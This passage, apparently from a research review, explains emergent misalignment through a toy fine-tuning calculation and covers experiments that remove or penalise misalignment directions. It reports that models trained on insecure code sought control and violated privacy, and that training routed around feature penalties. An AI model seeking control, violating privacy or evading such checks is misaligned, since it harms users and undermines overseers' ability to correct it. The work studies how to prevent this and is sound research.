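Soligo and colleagues (2026) describe broad misalignment as a solution that training reaches easily. A small calculation shows how an existing direction could make this happen. Suppose fine-tuning has to change some output by 1 on coding prompts. It can adjust g, which acts through an existing direction that affects all kinds of answers, or n, which acts only on code. The existing direction already has a strong influence on the output, so a change in g counts three times as much (an invented figure):

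change on code = 3g + n,

change elsewhere = 3g.

Gradient descent from (0, 0) moves g three times as fast as n and ends at g = 0.3 and n = 0.1. The change on code is then 1, as required, but the change elsewhere is 0.9. The solution g = 0 and n = 1 fits the coding data equally well and has no effect elsewhere, but it is more than three times as far from the starting point, so training on the coding data alone doesn't reach it. Adding examples with good answers from other subjects would change this, because they would require g to stay at zero.

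If this account is right, removing the existing directions during fine-tuning should prevent the general change. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that with these directions completely removed, the misalignment did not return during a second pass through the training data. In other work, researchers only penalised activity in features linked to misalignment, and training had bypassed the penalty by the second pass. A penalty on the direction for a particular trait also failed, because the model came to represent the trait along other directions. The existing directions therefore seem to be the easiest route to misalignment but not the only one.

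Emergent misalignment is the case in this section with the best evidence that a whole model changed its behaviour by reusing something it already had. But the directions do not yet explain all the differences between models. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work in which models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on incorrect advice made directly harmful recommendations. A single shared direction would not by itself produce this difference. The paper also notes that the competing explanations are hard to compare because researchers have tested them on different models and data, and it concludes that why the effect is so broad remains an open question.

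*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers another possibility, that harmful fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep different personas distinct. This could happen alongside a shift towards a harmful persona or instead of one. To separate the two effects, the paper proposes fine-tuning a model on harmful data while also training it to answer questionnaires as various personas the way it did before fine-tuning. If the assistant still became harmful while the other personas stayed distinct, the shift would not depend on this damage.

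All of this internal evidence came after Betley and colleagues had seen the behaviour, so nobody used it to predict that training on insecure code would affect answers about other subjects. The evidence has already suggested ways to reverse or prevent the change in behaviour.
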